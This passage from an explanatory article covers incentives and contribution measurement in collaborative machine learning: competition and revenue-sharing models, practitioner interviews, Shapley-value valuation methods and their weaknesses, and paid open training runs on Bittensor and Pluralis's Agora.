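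In this model, each company also fine-tunes the shared model on all its own data before using it. A company can therefore keep records out of the joint training and still benefit from them privately, which makes withholding data more attractive.

Competing companies always earn less profit than they would if each had a market to itself. The effect of competition on the shared model depends on the cost of contributing data. When the cost is high, companies that earn less also contribute less, and the model gets worse. When it is low, competition can improve the model, because each company needs a good one to survive.

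Revenue sharing can give an institution a reason to contribute more data. Suppose a bank could contribute more records at a cost of \$10,000, which would raise its own revenue by \$5,000 and its rival's by \$30,000. Without revenue sharing, the bank would lose \$5,000 by contributing. If the two banks split all revenue equally, it would receive half of the extra \$35,000, or \$17,500, and gain \$7,500 after costs. In the researchers' experiments with handwritten digits and small photographs, revenue sharing greatly improved both profits and the shared model's accuracy.

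Two companies that share revenue have little reason to undercut each other, so part of the extra profit could come from charging customers higher prices. A competition authority might object to that even if the model improved.

Huang, Dachille and Liu (2024), in *Coopetition in Heterogeneous Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, study an established company that at first sells its service alone and later decides whether to train with a new rival. In their numerical results, the two train together only when the gain from a better model outweighs the loss from stronger competition. The established company may sell less in the first period when the two companies' data differ.

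### What people who run these projects report

The theory predicts that unequal partners will often stay apart, and that payments or unequal terms could sometimes bring them together. Kuo and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether anyone uses such terms. Between May and September 2025, they interviewed 21 people who had worked on cross-silo projects, each by video for 30 to 60 minutes. Ten worked for platforms that supply the software or infrastructure, seven were researchers, and four came from organisations that own data. Eleven of the 21 described systems already running.

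Everyone interviewed said their projects relied on legal contracts between organisations with an established relationship. The contracts cover how training works, what data each member must supply, who may use the model and what happens to a member that breaks the rules. A contract does not stop a member from sabotaging the model, but it lets the others retaliate, and this gave them enough trust to proceed.

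Every running system also had one trusted coordinator, usually the member that led the consortium, though platforms sometimes took on part of the job. The coordinator brings in new members, arranges contracts, combines the updates and monitors the system. One interviewee at a financial organisation found that outside partners wanted to deal only with the coordinator. In larger groups, an "inner circle" of experienced members makes most of the decisions, and the rest are content to follow.

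Consortium members tend to be similar in size. Many of those interviewed worried about fairness, because the organisation with the least data often gains the most from a shared model. Consortia use the simplest solution, in which all members contribute roughly equal amounts and get the final model.

Clients and platforms were not actively considering formal ways to measure or pay for contributions. In the only real project where anyone had measured contributions, academic researchers did so with a separate system outside the members' network. A platform employee thought that valuing data "probably needs to be figured out case by case" and that members should first ask what they could all gain.

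Interviewees' concerns about differences in data were also simpler than those in most research papers. They talked about who had more records at least as often as about whose records were of a different kind. This could be a mistake, because in the model-sharing game three large hospitals with equal amounts of data can all lose by averaging their models. Few interviewees worried about this possibility. Kuo and colleagues point out that, outside simulations, it is hard to tell whether differences in data caused a poor result.

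### Why some projects never start

Many of the obstacles to training together arise before institutions discuss payment. Some organisations had never heard of federated learning, and others still kept their data in spreadsheets. Members may use different names for the same data field, and each member's legal team has to approve the project. Privacy law differs between countries and even between states or provinces.

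One researcher who had worked on a fraud-detection prototype could not get even the partner company's fraud rate, so the team used typical industry figures. The same researcher described a project that failed because the researchers wanted a finished product more than the company did. Recruiting clients was easy when they had already decided they wanted federated learning. In another project, a research programme compensated clients for taking part.

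Kuo and colleagues compared the interviews with the abstracts of the 200 most cited papers on cross-silo federated learning. The papers focus on reducing communication and handling differences in data, while the interviewees talked more about a lack of awareness, what platforms should do, and legal requirements. The researchers conclude that the literature largely does not match practice.

The contrast is probably real, but the method exaggerates it. In each of six areas, the researchers compared the most frequent topic in the abstracts with the most frequent topic in the interviews, which tends to make the two sides look different. Highly cited papers are also older on average, and an abstract can leave out a practical problem that the paper discusses at length.

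Most of the interviews concerned healthcare or finance, and Kuo and colleagues describe their perspective as mostly American, although ten of the 21 interviewees worked outside the United States. Only four interviewees came from organisations that own data, so most of what the study reports about clients' motives comes from people who work with those clients. Platform employees may prefer to describe problems that a platform can solve.

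More importantly, everyone interviewed already worked in the field, so the sample would miss a small clinic that was never invited or a large bank that dismissed the idea after one meeting. The study can show what terms existing projects use, but not how many institutions those terms keep out.

### A consortium of drug companies

The AISB network of drug companies, with Apheris as its neutral party, fits much of this description. Its protein model meets the first condition for joining, since it outperformed any model a partner could train alone. Nobody has reported how the model affected each company's profits. Rivalry may matter less here than between taxi companies, because predicting a protein's structure is an early step in research, and each company then applies the model to its own drug candidates. Weaker rivalry would mean a low $\gamma$ in Tsoy and Konstantinov's model, where even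 partners with quite different amounts of data gain from pooling it.

MELLODDY, an earlier drug-discovery project, had ten members, few enough for a coordinator to negotiate with each one individually. That would take ten contracts, whereas separate contracts between every pair of members would take 45.

### Do contracts make payment schemes unnecessary?

Formal incentive schemes may be absent because nobody needs them. A contract can set a minimum contribution and a penalty for missing it, which removes much of the reason to free-ride. If everyone contributes about the same, nobody has to calculate what each record is worth. The failures interviewees described also had causes that no payment formula would fix, such as a company having no real use for the product.

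The other explanation is that consortia consist of equals because they have no accepted way to include anyone else. A rule of equal contributions works well for those who can meet it, but it excludes a small hospital whose patient data might be especially informative. Under such a rule, the two taxi companies with 8 million and 2 million trips would forgo \$7.6 million in combined profit. Several interviewees were interested in a marketplace where data owners could set their own prices, which suggests that existing arrangements do not meet every need.

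Both explanations are partly right, for different groups. Contracts seem to work well for a few institutions of similar size that already know each other. For unequal partners, agreement depends on whether training together creates a gain large enough to share. In the example with 5, 5 and 25 records, the two small hospitals gain by training together, but adding the large hospital creates no further gain, so the large hospital is right to stay out. The taxi companies would gain by training together, but they need a payment to do so.

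A fixed fee in an ordinary contract would be enough for that payment, but the companies would have difficulty agreeing on the amount. The larger company would have to know roughly how much its data would help its rival, and the smaller one would have every reason to understate that benefit.

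## How can each client's contribution be measured?

The two taxi companies could agree on a fee more easily if they could measure how much each company's records improve the model. A consortium that shares its profits according to contribution needs the same measurement. The obvious method is to train the model with and without a client's data and compare the results, but the difference depends on which other clients take part.

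### Three hospitals, two of them alike

Suppose hospitals A, B and C train a model together. B and C serve the same district, so their records are nearly interchangeable. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each group of hospitals would gain over an untrained model.

| Hospitals training | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| A | 20 |
| B | 10 |
| C | 10 |
| A and B | 30 |
| A and C | 30 |
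| B and C | 12 |
| A, B and C | 32 |

A client's leave-one-out value is the accuracy the group would lose without it. Without A, the accuracy gain falls from 32 to 12, so A's value is 20. Without B, it falls only to 30, so B's value is 2. C's value is also 2.

B and C both look almost worthless because each can substitute for the other. If the consortium relied on these values and expelled both, it would expect to lose 4 points but would lose 12. The three values also add up to only 24, which leaves 8 points that nobody gets credit for.

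The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, deals with both problems. If the hospitals joined one at a time, each could be credited with the improvement it brought on arrival. A hospital's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible joining order.

| Order of joining | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| A, C, B | 20 | 2 | 10 |
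| B, A, C | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| B, C, A | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| Average | 20 | 6 | 6 |

The values now add up to 32. If the model earned \$320,000, A would receive \$200,000 and the others \$60,000 each. Dividing the money in proportion to leave-one-out values would instead give A about \$267,000 and the others \$27,000 each.

For $N$ clients, with $v(S)$ as the gain from a group $S$, the Shapley value of client $i$ is

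$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)}{\binom{N-1}{|S|}},$$

where the sum runs over all groups without client $i$. It is the only rule that meets four conditions at once. The values add up to the total gain, clients that contribute equally get equal values, a client that never adds anything gets zero, and the values for two separate tasks can simply be added together.

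These conditions describe how to divide an existing gain fairly. Alkarmi and colleagues showed that paying institutions by Shapley value can still lead them to contribute too much data.

### Why exact values are expensive

Ten clients can form 1,024 different groups, counting the empty one. If training each group's model took an hour, training all of them one after another would take about six weeks. With 100 clients there are about $10^{30}$ groups, far too many for any computer to train a model for each.

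Each extra client doubles the work of calculating exact contribution values. In *Rewarding the Heroes*, Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026) needed more than five hours to calculate them for 16 clients on a machine with eight high-end graphics processors. On the same machine, 30 clients would take almost ten years.

### Valuing one round at a time

Retraining is unnecessary if the server keeps the clients' updates. Wang, Rausch and colleagues (2020), in *A Principled Approach to Data Valuation for Federated Learning*, proposed the federated Shapley value, which divides the improvement from each round among the clients in that round's cohort:

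1. The server collects the cohort's updates as usual.
2. For each subset of the cohort, it averages just those updates, applies the average to the current model and measures the resulting accuracy on test data.
3. It calculates Shapley values from these results. Clients outside the cohort get zero for the round.
4. After training, it adds up each client's values from all the rounds.

In one experiment, Wang and colleagues used ten of 100 clients in each of 25 rounds. Calculating the clients' contributions exactly would take about 25,600 tests of averaged models. Each test is much quicker than training a model, and the clients do no extra work.

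The researchers gave 20 of the 100 clients some wrong labels and checked whether low contribution values would identify those clients. When all clients held similar data, leave-one-out worked about as well as the federated Shapley value. When each client held only a few kinds of handwritten digit, the federated Shapley value identified the clients with wrong labels more reliably.

However, the method favours clients that take part early. Suppose accuracy rises by 60 points in the first round and by half a point in the fiftieth. Ten equally useful clients would each get 6 points of credit in the first round, but another ten with the same data would each get 0.05 in the fiftieth.

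Wang and colleagues noticed this inflation and tried rescaling each round's values to a common size. This made faulty clients much easier to spot, but the values no longer added up to the model's total gain, so the rescaled version may be better for finding bad data than for dividing money.

### Testing fewer combinations

A server can estimate Shapley values by drawing joining orders at random and averaging the credit each client receives. This takes far fewer tests than an exact calculation when there are many clients, but not when there are few. Suppose the server wants every value in a round to be within 0.05 of the truth with 95% probability, on a scale where 1 is perfect accuracy. By Wang and colleagues' formula, a cohort of 100 would need about 660,000 tests instead of $10^{30}$. A cohort of ten would need about 48,000, so the server would do better to test all 1,024 possible groups.

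Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *GTG-Shapley*, found that testing models took about 98.5% of the calculation time once the server reused updates. To reduce testing, their method skips rounds in which the model barely improved and stops working through a joining order once the remaining clients would add little. It also regularly places each client near the front of an order, where clients receive most of the credit.

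In tests with ten clients and handwritten digits, the method's estimates were within 0.01 of the true values in four of five settings. The error was larger when clients held different mixes of digits, which is where valuation matters most. When all clients had equivalent data, the method was 7.4 times faster than the best alternative. If ten clients share a gain of 0.8, the average client's value is 0.08, so an error of 0.01 is an eighth of that value.

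*DPVS-Shapley* (Yin, Guo and Qin, 2024) shortens each test instead, by leaving out most of the test examples that the model has recently classified correctly every time, which made up roughly 30% to 90% of the examples, depending on the dataset.

To handle more clients, Cheng and colleagues group those with similar updates and value each group as a single client. With 100 clients there are about ten groups. They divide each group's value among its members with a simpler formula. The table gives the rank correlation of the estimates, where 1 means a method puts the clients in exactly the right order.

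| Task | Clients | Time for exact or near-exact values | GTG-Shapley | Cheng and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | 16 | 5.1 hours | 0.810 in 12 seconds | 0.985 in 0.5 seconds |
| Chest X-rays | 100 | 5.3 hours | 0.782 in 5 minutes | 0.965 in 14 seconds |
| Handwritten characters | 500 | 2.6 hours | 0.795 in 4 minutes | 0.952 in 7 seconds |
| Next-word prediction | 1,000 | 6.7 hours | Too slow to finish | 0.941 in 26 seconds |

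Exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute for 100 or more clients, so only the first row can compare the methods with them. The other rows must use an estimate, such as one from 10,000 random orderings of the clients.

The formula that divides a group's value also exaggerates small differences between clients. It scores each client by how closely its update matches the direction that would improve the model on the server's test data, and gives clients with higher scores a larger share. In one of the paper's examples, a moderate difference in this score gives one client 148 times as much as another in the same group. A hospital might therefore accept its rank but object to its payment.

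### The test data decide what counts

All these methods need test data, and a client gets credit only for improvements that can be measured on that data. If A is a children's hospital and the test set contains only adults, A's measured value could be close to zero. The hospitals would then have to negotiate what the test set contains, because it affects how much credit each one gets.

Unusual data can look like sabotage. Some defences against attackers discard updates far from the average, including those from a hospital with rare cases. Cheng and colleagues marked certain clients in the X-ray task as especially valuable and measured how often each method ranked one of them above an ordinary honest client. Their own method did so 99% of the time, compared with 80% for GTG-Shapley and 65% for a method not based on Shapley values. Ranking clients this way requires a trusted test set that also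 represents the rare cases.

Kuznetsov and Wang (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value*, use the server's data differently. In each round, the server trains the current model on its own validation data and records the change as a reference. It then scores each group of clients by how close the average of their updates comes to that reference:

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{1 + \lVert \Delta_S - \Delta_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2 / \lVert \Delta_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2}.$$

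Here $\Delta_S$ is the group's average update and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference. Suppose the model has a single parameter and the reference is +2. An honest client also returns +2, while a client with wrong labels returns −2.

| Clients | Average update | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.5 |
| Honest client | +2 | 1.0 |
| Client with wrong labels | −2 | 0.2 |
| Both | 0 | 0.5 |

The honest client's Shapley value for the round is 0.4, and the other client's is −0.4. The server adds up each client's values over time and uses the total as the client's weight in the average, with negative totals counted as zero. The values in a round sum to at most 0.5, so a large jump in accuracy at the start of training no longer dominates the result.

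Kuznetsov and Wang simulated 100 clients, with ten training in each of 500 rounds. In separate tests, 20 or 50 of the clients had systematically wrong labels. In both tests, the method reached higher final accuracy than the methods it was compared with and gave the clients with wrong labels much less weight.

But this score favors clients whose data resemble the server's own. A client's update moves away from the reference when its labels are wrong, but it can also move away when the labels are correct and the server's data include no similar patients.

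### Identical clients, different values

When only some clients train in each round, a client's measured value also depends on how often the server happens to choose it. In *Improving Fairness for Data Valuation in Horizontal Federated Learning*, Fan, Fang and colleagues (2021) gave two of ten clients identical data and trained for ten rounds with three clients per round. They repeated this 50 times, and in 65% of the runs, one of the two clients' federated Shapley values was less than half the other's.

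In each round of this experiment, the server had a 47% chance of picking only one of the two clients. Their values would be equal on average over many training runs, but a consortium trains its model and pays only once.

Fan and colleagues estimate what each client would have earned if it had always taken part. They use a table with a row for every round and a column for every possible group of clients. With ten clients and three per round, the server can observe only eight of the 1,024 entries in each row. The researchers prove that, for certain simple models, the full table follows a small number of patterns, and they find the same in experiments with neural networks. The server can therefore estimate the missing entries through matrix completion, much as a film service predicts ratings for films that a customer has not seen.

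In tests, the two identical clients usually received much closer values. The method was also better in most cases at finding the ten clients out of 100 that had wrong labels.

Measuring every client's contribution requires at least one round in which all clients take part, because the server cannot estimate the contribution of a client it has never observed. For ten clients, that round takes about as much communication as three or four ordinary rounds. With 10 million phones and 1,000 taking part in each ordinary round, it would take as much as 10,000 rounds, five times the 2,000 in a typical project. The phones would also never all be available at once.

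Without this correction, at least 8 million of those 10 million phones would have a value of zero because the server never used them. Kuznetsov and Wang's method also gives absent clients zero, but in their simulation each client trained about 50 times, and two identical clients would typically differ by only about eight rounds of training.

Adding up values across rounds also requires the server to recognise returning clients, and phones usually have no lasting identifier. A client could also profit by registering under several names. Suppose two clients hold the same data and split a value of 10 equally. If one registers under three names, the server counts four identical clients and credits each with 2.5, so the client with three names collects 7.5 instead of 5.

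### When the server sees only the sum

Secure aggregation hides the individual updates that all these methods use. The server has only the model before the round and the model after it. A client has both models and its own update, so it can compute two more models, the old one with only its update added and the new one with its update removed.

The client can therefore calculate its own leave-one-out value, but the server has to trust the value the client reports. *Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) points out that a selfish client could report a higher value, and proposes two alternatives for institutions.

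Their Fair-Private score averages what the group would lose without the client and what the client alone would add to the untrained or previous model. The server then rescales the scores so that they add up to the total gain. For hospital B, the average is (2 + 10)/2 = 6, and for A it is 20, the same as their Shapley values. With more clients the match is only approximate, because the score ignores groups of intermediate size. Each client still reports its own numbers, so B could raise its score from 6 to about 11.1 by claiming that the group would lose 20 points without it instead of 2.

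With the other score, Everybody-Else, each client assesses the rest of the group instead of itself. B can measure what A and C achieve together, but not A's contribution alone. A and C add 22 points to B's 10 and would gain 30 without B, so B reports the average, 26. C also reports 26, and A reports 12 for B and C. A client's score is the sum of the other clients' reports divided by $(N-1)^2$, again rescaled to the total gain.

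| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 20 | 2 | 2 | 24 |
| Shapley value | 20 | 6 | 6 | 32 |
| Fair-Private | 20 | 6 | 6 | 32 |
| Everybody-Else | 13 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 32 |

Jaramillo Velez and colleagues tested the scores on three sets of medical images and one of ordinary photographs. With nine clients, both scores had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.98 with the true Shapley value, compared with 0.48 to 0.75 for leave-one-out. Their correlation with a round-by-round Shapley value fell from at least 0.89 with nine clients to between 0.84 and 0.87 with 15.

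### Good rankings, poor payments

Everybody-Else ranks clients well but makes their scores almost equal. If nine of ten hospitals each added 10 points of accuracy and the tenth added nothing, splitting \$100,000 in proportion to these scores would give the tenth \$9,877 and each of the others \$10,014. The researchers accept that a client contributing nothing can get a positive score, but in a group of this size that client receives almost as much as the others.

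Before comparing the size of the scores with Shapley values, they subtracted the lowest score from everyone's. That restores the differences, but a consortium could not pay its members this way. In the three-hospital example, B and C would both drop to zero and A would get all the money.

A client can also manipulate Everybody-Else, because its report affects every other client's score, though not its own before rescaling. If B reports 0 instead of 26, the scores of A and C fall to 6.5 and 3 while B's stays at 9.5. Rescaling the scores to add up to 32 then gives B 16, half the total. The researchers recognise that a client can lower the others' scores and suggest looking for suspicious reports or using medians. A report of 0 would be easy to catch, but clients might get away with smaller lies.

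Every client needs a copy of the test data to calculate either score. A dishonest client could train on that data and make its update look better than it is. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues assume that clients train honestly and lie only about their scores. They also assume that every client takes part in every round, and leave groups with changing members to future work.

### Calculating with encrypted models

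Another approach keeps the individual updates but encrypts them. *Secure Shapley Value for Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Zheng, Cao and Yoshikawa, 2023) uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a server do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without reading them. The server can then average and test the models of any group of institutions, with the institutions helping to decrypt some intermediate results.

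The institutions also supply the test data, which may be as sensitive as the training data. In the researchers' simpler design, one server tests encrypted models on encrypted data, but this is very slow. Their main design instead uses two servers and splits each test record into two numbers that look random on their own. For example, the number 7 could be split into 52 for one server and −45 for the other. Neither server can read the record unless they cooperate.

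The servers also skip easy test examples, because if two models both classify an example correctly, their average probably will too. Zheng and colleagues prove this for simple linear models, and it was nearly always true of the neural networks they tried. The table shows approximate calculation times, without splitting the work between processors.

| Task | Without encryption | One server | Two servers | Two servers, skipping easy examples |
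|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting news articles | 3 minutes | 73 minutes | 18 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Bank marketing | 4 minutes | 49 minutes | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| Handwritten digits | 17 minutes | 76 hours | 11 hours | 3 hours |
| Predicting microRNA targets | 2.4 hours | 114 hours | 21 hours | 10 hours |

On the bank task, the two-server version was faster than the unencrypted calculation, which suggests that the researchers had not optimised the unencrypted one. On the larger tasks, the encrypted calculation took about 4 to 11 times as long as the unencrypted one, even with skipping. A consortium that trains for days could probably accept the extra time, especially since running the two-server calculation in parallel made it about ten times faster on these tasks.

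Sampling random orders multiplied the error by between 2 and 30 and left the running time almost unchanged, because with so few clients the servers still tested nearly every group.

The method protects the updates only if the two servers never share what they hold with each other. Zheng and colleagues consider this reasonable for two cloud companies with reputations to protect. They also assume that the institutions follow the rules, although a hospital could raise its measured value by choosing test records that resemble its own patients. The results also reveal information, because the others learn from a low value that a hospital's data did not help much.

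### What differential privacy limits

Valuation is meant to detect how much one client changed the model, but client-level differential privacy limits that change. How much the two conflict depends on the privacy parameter ε.

Suppose that training without a certain phone produces a model with at least 90% accuracy half the time. If ε is 0.1, adding the phone can raise that chance to about 55% at most, so no test of the finished model could show that the phone made a large difference. With an ε of about 4.7, as in Google's best new English keyboard model, the chance could rise to 99.5%, so the guarantee puts almost no limit on how much difference the phone could make.

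A single phone has very little effect on the model's accuracy, because it supplies only one of 6,500 contributions in a round, and the training program caps each contribution's influence and adds noise. Suppose a phone improves accuracy by 0.001 points, while random variation between training runs is typically 0.1 points. The company would have to train about 20,000 models with the phone and 20,000 without it just to make the random error as small as the effect.

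The phone's data may still be useful. The guarantee limits the effect of one phone, but many phones together can have a large effect because the exponent in the guarantee grows with the size of the group. If one phone can make an outcome at most $e^{0.1}$ (about 1.1) times as likely, then 50 phones can make it up to $e^{5}$ (about 148) times as likely. If removing 100,000 phones lowers accuracy by a full point, comparing one training run with them and one without them would probably reveal the drop.

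The guarantee also applies only to what the system releases. A server that can see individual updates could value them before adding any noise. But publishing a value, or basing a payment on it, releases more information that depends on people's data, and the model's guarantee does not cover this. The server would have to add noise to the values as well. Another option is to add noise to each client's update before valuation, but Jaramillo Velez and colleagues note that this made an earlier scheme much less useful.

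### What each setting can pay for

A consortium of ten hospitals can pay its members for their measured contributions. The members have known identities and can all train in every round, so none is valued less because it happened to miss one. The server can also test all 1,024 possible groups of members. If the hospitals let the server see their updates, they can use the federated Shapley value directly. Otherwise, they can use the encrypted version. Under secure aggregation, they would have to rely on reports from members, which an auditor could check by repeating a few calculations.

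Measuring contributions is most useful when partners are unequal, and the consortia of near-equals that Kuo and colleagues studied were not considering it. Even unequal partners should not base payments on differences smaller than the method's error. They could agree on a few broad payment bands, or on equal pay for anyone whose measured value falls within a certain range.

A company that trains on phones can pay for participation, for example with a fixed amount for each completed round or accepted upload. This requires no test data and no access to individual updates, but it pays as much for useless data as for excellent data. Open training projects that score anonymous participants during training can pay for quality only because they examine each submission, which secure aggregation is meant to prevent.

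The company could also measure the value of whole groups, for example by region or dialect. Three groups have only eight combinations, so the company can compute their Shapley values exactly. Suppose a keyboard model gains 12 points of accuracy in total and speakers of one dialect account for 3 of them. That group would receive \$250,000 of a \$1 million budget, or \$1.25 for each of its 200,000 phones.

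Google's stored uploads would make such a comparison easier, because its program could leave out one group's uploads and train again without any more work from people's phones. Each additional result would use some of the privacy budget, though, and Google has not reported trying this.

The company could use group values to work out where to recruit more phones and how much it could afford to offer there. But group values would not give individual owners a reason to supply better data, because each owner in the example receives \$1.25 whether or not their phone's data helped.

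## What happens when anyone may join and is paid?

Some projects pay strangers to train language models on their own computers. Like phone owners, these participants have unequal hardware and can leave at any moment. But each has a lasting account, like a consortium member, so the organisers can score their work over time. Participants supply computing power rather than private data, and usually train on public text.

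Most of the projects described here run on Bittensor, a blockchain with its own digital token, TAO. FalconX's *State of Bittensor* counts 128 such projects, called subnets. Bittensor regularly creates new tokens and divides them among the subnets. Within each subnet, validators score the participants, and the scores determine how many tokens each participant receives.

### How Gauntlet scores participants

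Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe a scoring system called Gauntlet. Anyone can register without approval. In each round, participants train the shared model and upload their updates to cloud storage during a short time window. A validator then does the following:

1. It runs quick checks on many participants. An update must arrive on time and in the right format. Each participant also sends a few of its model's parameters, which show roughly how many steps its copy is out of line with the validator's. More than three steps counts as a failure.
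2. It picks a few participants at random and measures the model's loss before and after applying each one's update.
3. It ranks these participants by how much they lowered the loss, then adjusts their long-term ratings, much as a chess federation does after a tournament.
4. It tests whether each of them did its own computation.

For participant $k$, the second step measures

$$\text{improvement}_k = L(w) - L(w + \beta\,\Delta_k),$$

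where $L$ is the loss on a sample of text, $w$ is the current model and $\Delta_k$ is the participant's update. The factor $\beta$ makes the step smaller than in real training, because a single participant's update is noisy.

A participant's score can vary widely from one round to the next. Rankings within a round are more consistent, so Gauntlet bases its ratings on them. In a simulation, a participant that processed twice the usual amount of text soon earned a higher rating, while the rating of one that had fallen three rounds behind dropped.

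The fourth step is necessary because everyone can see the uploaded updates, so a participant could copy someone else's. A participant could also register twice and submit the same work under both names. The validator assigns each participant its own portion of text and checks whether the update improves the model more on that portion than on random text. An honest update usually does, while a copied one does only about half the time.

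The validator records +1 or −1 for each test and keeps a running average, which stays near zero for a participant who copies others' work. Each failure in the quick checks multiplies this average by 0.75, so five failures in a row would cut it by about three quarters. The final score is the average multiplied by the participant's rating.

Each participant's payment is proportional to the square of the difference between their score and the lowest score. If four participants score 1, 2, 3 and 5, they receive 0%, 5%, 19% and 76% of the tokens. Lidin and colleagues chose this rule so that someone with ten graphics processors would combine them into one strong participant instead of registering ten weak ones. A fraudster who returned random numbers from a thousand accounts would earn almost nothing under this rule, although the same attack could defeat a payment scheme for phones.

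A participant might pass the test for copying by copying most of an update and adding a little training on its assigned text, because the test records only which improvement was larger. The short upload window leaves little time to do this.

### From 1.2 billion to 72 billion parameters

Lidin and colleagues used Gauntlet to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. The validators tested five participants per round, and the updates from the 15 participants with the highest scores were averaged with equal weight. On three standard tests of common sense and school science, the model scored within half a percentage point of one trained conventionally for the same number of steps.

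The paid participants may have used more computing power to reach this result. The conventional model was trained on 120 billion word pieces, while the researchers estimate that the participants processed between 100 and 200 billion. The open run also improved faster in the first half of training. This suggests that participants processed extra text or tuned their settings to earn more, an incentive that a flat fee per round would not have given them.

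*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, much larger run, which trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion word pieces and used Gauntlet to select whose updates to include. Each participant needed at least eight B200s, powerful data-centre processors. At least 70 accounts contributed over the run. On average, 24.4 were active in a round and the system used updates from 16.9, with a limit of 20.

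The surplus covered for dropouts, like the extra phones that Google invited to each round. Participation was still lower than planned, so the researchers had to lengthen the training schedule to reach their target amount of text.

The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, trained on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6% but did better on several other tests. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, compares the finished model to an ordinary language model of 2023 or 2024, so open training had reached a useful size but was well behind the best models.

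Anyone could join the run, but few could afford the hardware. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz puts the rent for eight B200s at about \$50 per hour. Each round took about 21 minutes and, with the average number of contributors, covered about 200 million word pieces. At that pace, the whole run would have taken about 80 days. At Cruz's hourly rate, computers for 24 participants would have cost more than \$2 million. Participants who rented their machines must have expected tokens worth at least their share of this cost.

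### Why winner-takes-all rewards led to hoarding

Cruz works on a competing system, IOTA, which replaced an earlier contest on another Bittensor subnet. In that contest, each participant trained a complete model alone, and only the best model earned a reward. Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025) write in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* that this encouraged participants to hoard models. Sharing an improvement would have given rivals a better starting point for the next contest.

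IOTA splits one model into groups of layers, and each participant trains only one group. No participant needs a computer large enough for the whole model, and none has a complete model to hoard. Participants are paid in proportion to the number of batches for which they complete the training calculations. The credit for each batch expires after a set time, so they have to keep working to keep earning.

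To catch cheats, a validator picks a participant at random, starts from the same state and repeats the participant's calculations. Participants do not know when they are being checked. A fake account therefore earns nothing unless a real computer does its work. Quinque and colleagues also designed a reward based on Shapley values but left it out of the first release.

This check works only if everyone follows the same procedure, so IOTA gives participants no reason to find a better one. Gauntlet pays for results and lets participants choose their method, but its validators have to judge those results from noisy measurements.

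According to Cruz, IOTA's first public test, a 15-billion-parameter run opened to everyone in June 2025, collapsed almost immediately from overload and deliberate attacks. The team went back to a much smaller model and ran more than 700 experiments. Its later 100-billion-parameter run, Orion-100B, used 48 rented processors for about two days. Strangers could not join that run, so it is evidence that the engineering works but does not show whether the incentives do.

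Contests have since returned in another form. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes one that ran on Covenant's former subnet from June to August 2026. Participants started from the current best model, called the champion, trained it however they liked and submitted the result as a challenger. A challenger replaced the champion only if its loss was lower by more than a set margin, with high statistical confidence. Challengers won 203 of 2,163 duels.

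The best model has 8.6 billion parameters and averaged 62.3% on 11 tests, compared with 57.6% for Covenant's 72-billion-parameter model. Letting everyone start from the current champion removes much of the harm from hoarding. A participant could still hold back part of an improvement for a later duel, at the risk that a rival would win first. Participants could use any data, so the result does not show how much of the gain came from better training and how much from better data.

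### Agora and consumer hardware

Pluralis Research, a company outside Bittensor, has tried to open training to people with a single graphics card. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a 40-day run in May and June 2026 that trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion word pieces. The 330 outside machines mostly had consumer graphics cards. Each needed at least 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory and a fast internet connection.

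Agora divides the model into seven stages, and several machines hold copies of each stage. Coordinating programs send every piece of text through one machine per stage, favouring faster machines and skipping any that have failed. The copies of a stage stay similar because their machines regularly average a small part of their parameters in the background.

A new machine could disrupt the averaging by joining with an outdated copy of the model. It therefore spends 400 steps only receiving averages, then another 100 training on real text, before its own parameters count toward the average. At about 50 seconds per step, this takes roughly seven hours. Agora removes a machine that fails two out of three averaging rounds.

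Outside machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. With about 60 connected at once, the average stay was about three days, so the seven-hour introduction took up roughly a tenth of that time. Such a system could not use a phone available for only ten minutes.

Despite the turnover, the run processed about 170,000 word pieces per second, 63% of what a conventional cluster achieves with the same computing power. When many machines left at once, the model's loss rose, then recovered within a few thousand steps.

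Pluralis made the run more reliable by supplying 44 machines, including all those in the first and last stages, and by having only its own machines calculate the averages. It also capped outside machines at 60. Requests to join came from 612 internet addresses, and 208 of these got in, typically after several hours. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists a short follow-up test of a 13-billion-parameter model in September 2026.

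Contributors could see their score and rank on a public website, but giving them a share of the model's earnings was still only a plan. Pluralis' *A Third Path* proposes giving contributors part ownership of a model that no participant can copy in full. Users would have to access the model through the network, which could pass the income to the owners. Pluralis considers this essential because it expects volunteers alone will never supply enough computing power for the most advanced models.

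In the 2026 run, however, Pluralis had machines in all seven stages and stored copies of each stage's parameters, so it could have assembled the whole model itself. Contributors would have had to trust the company to share any income. The demand for places suggests that some people will take part without immediate payment, though they may have hoped a high score would be worth money later.

### When pay depends on a token's price

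Bittensor pays participants in newly created tokens, whose value depends on what buyers will pay for them. Participants can therefore earn money even if nobody wants the trained model, as long as people want to buy or hold the token.

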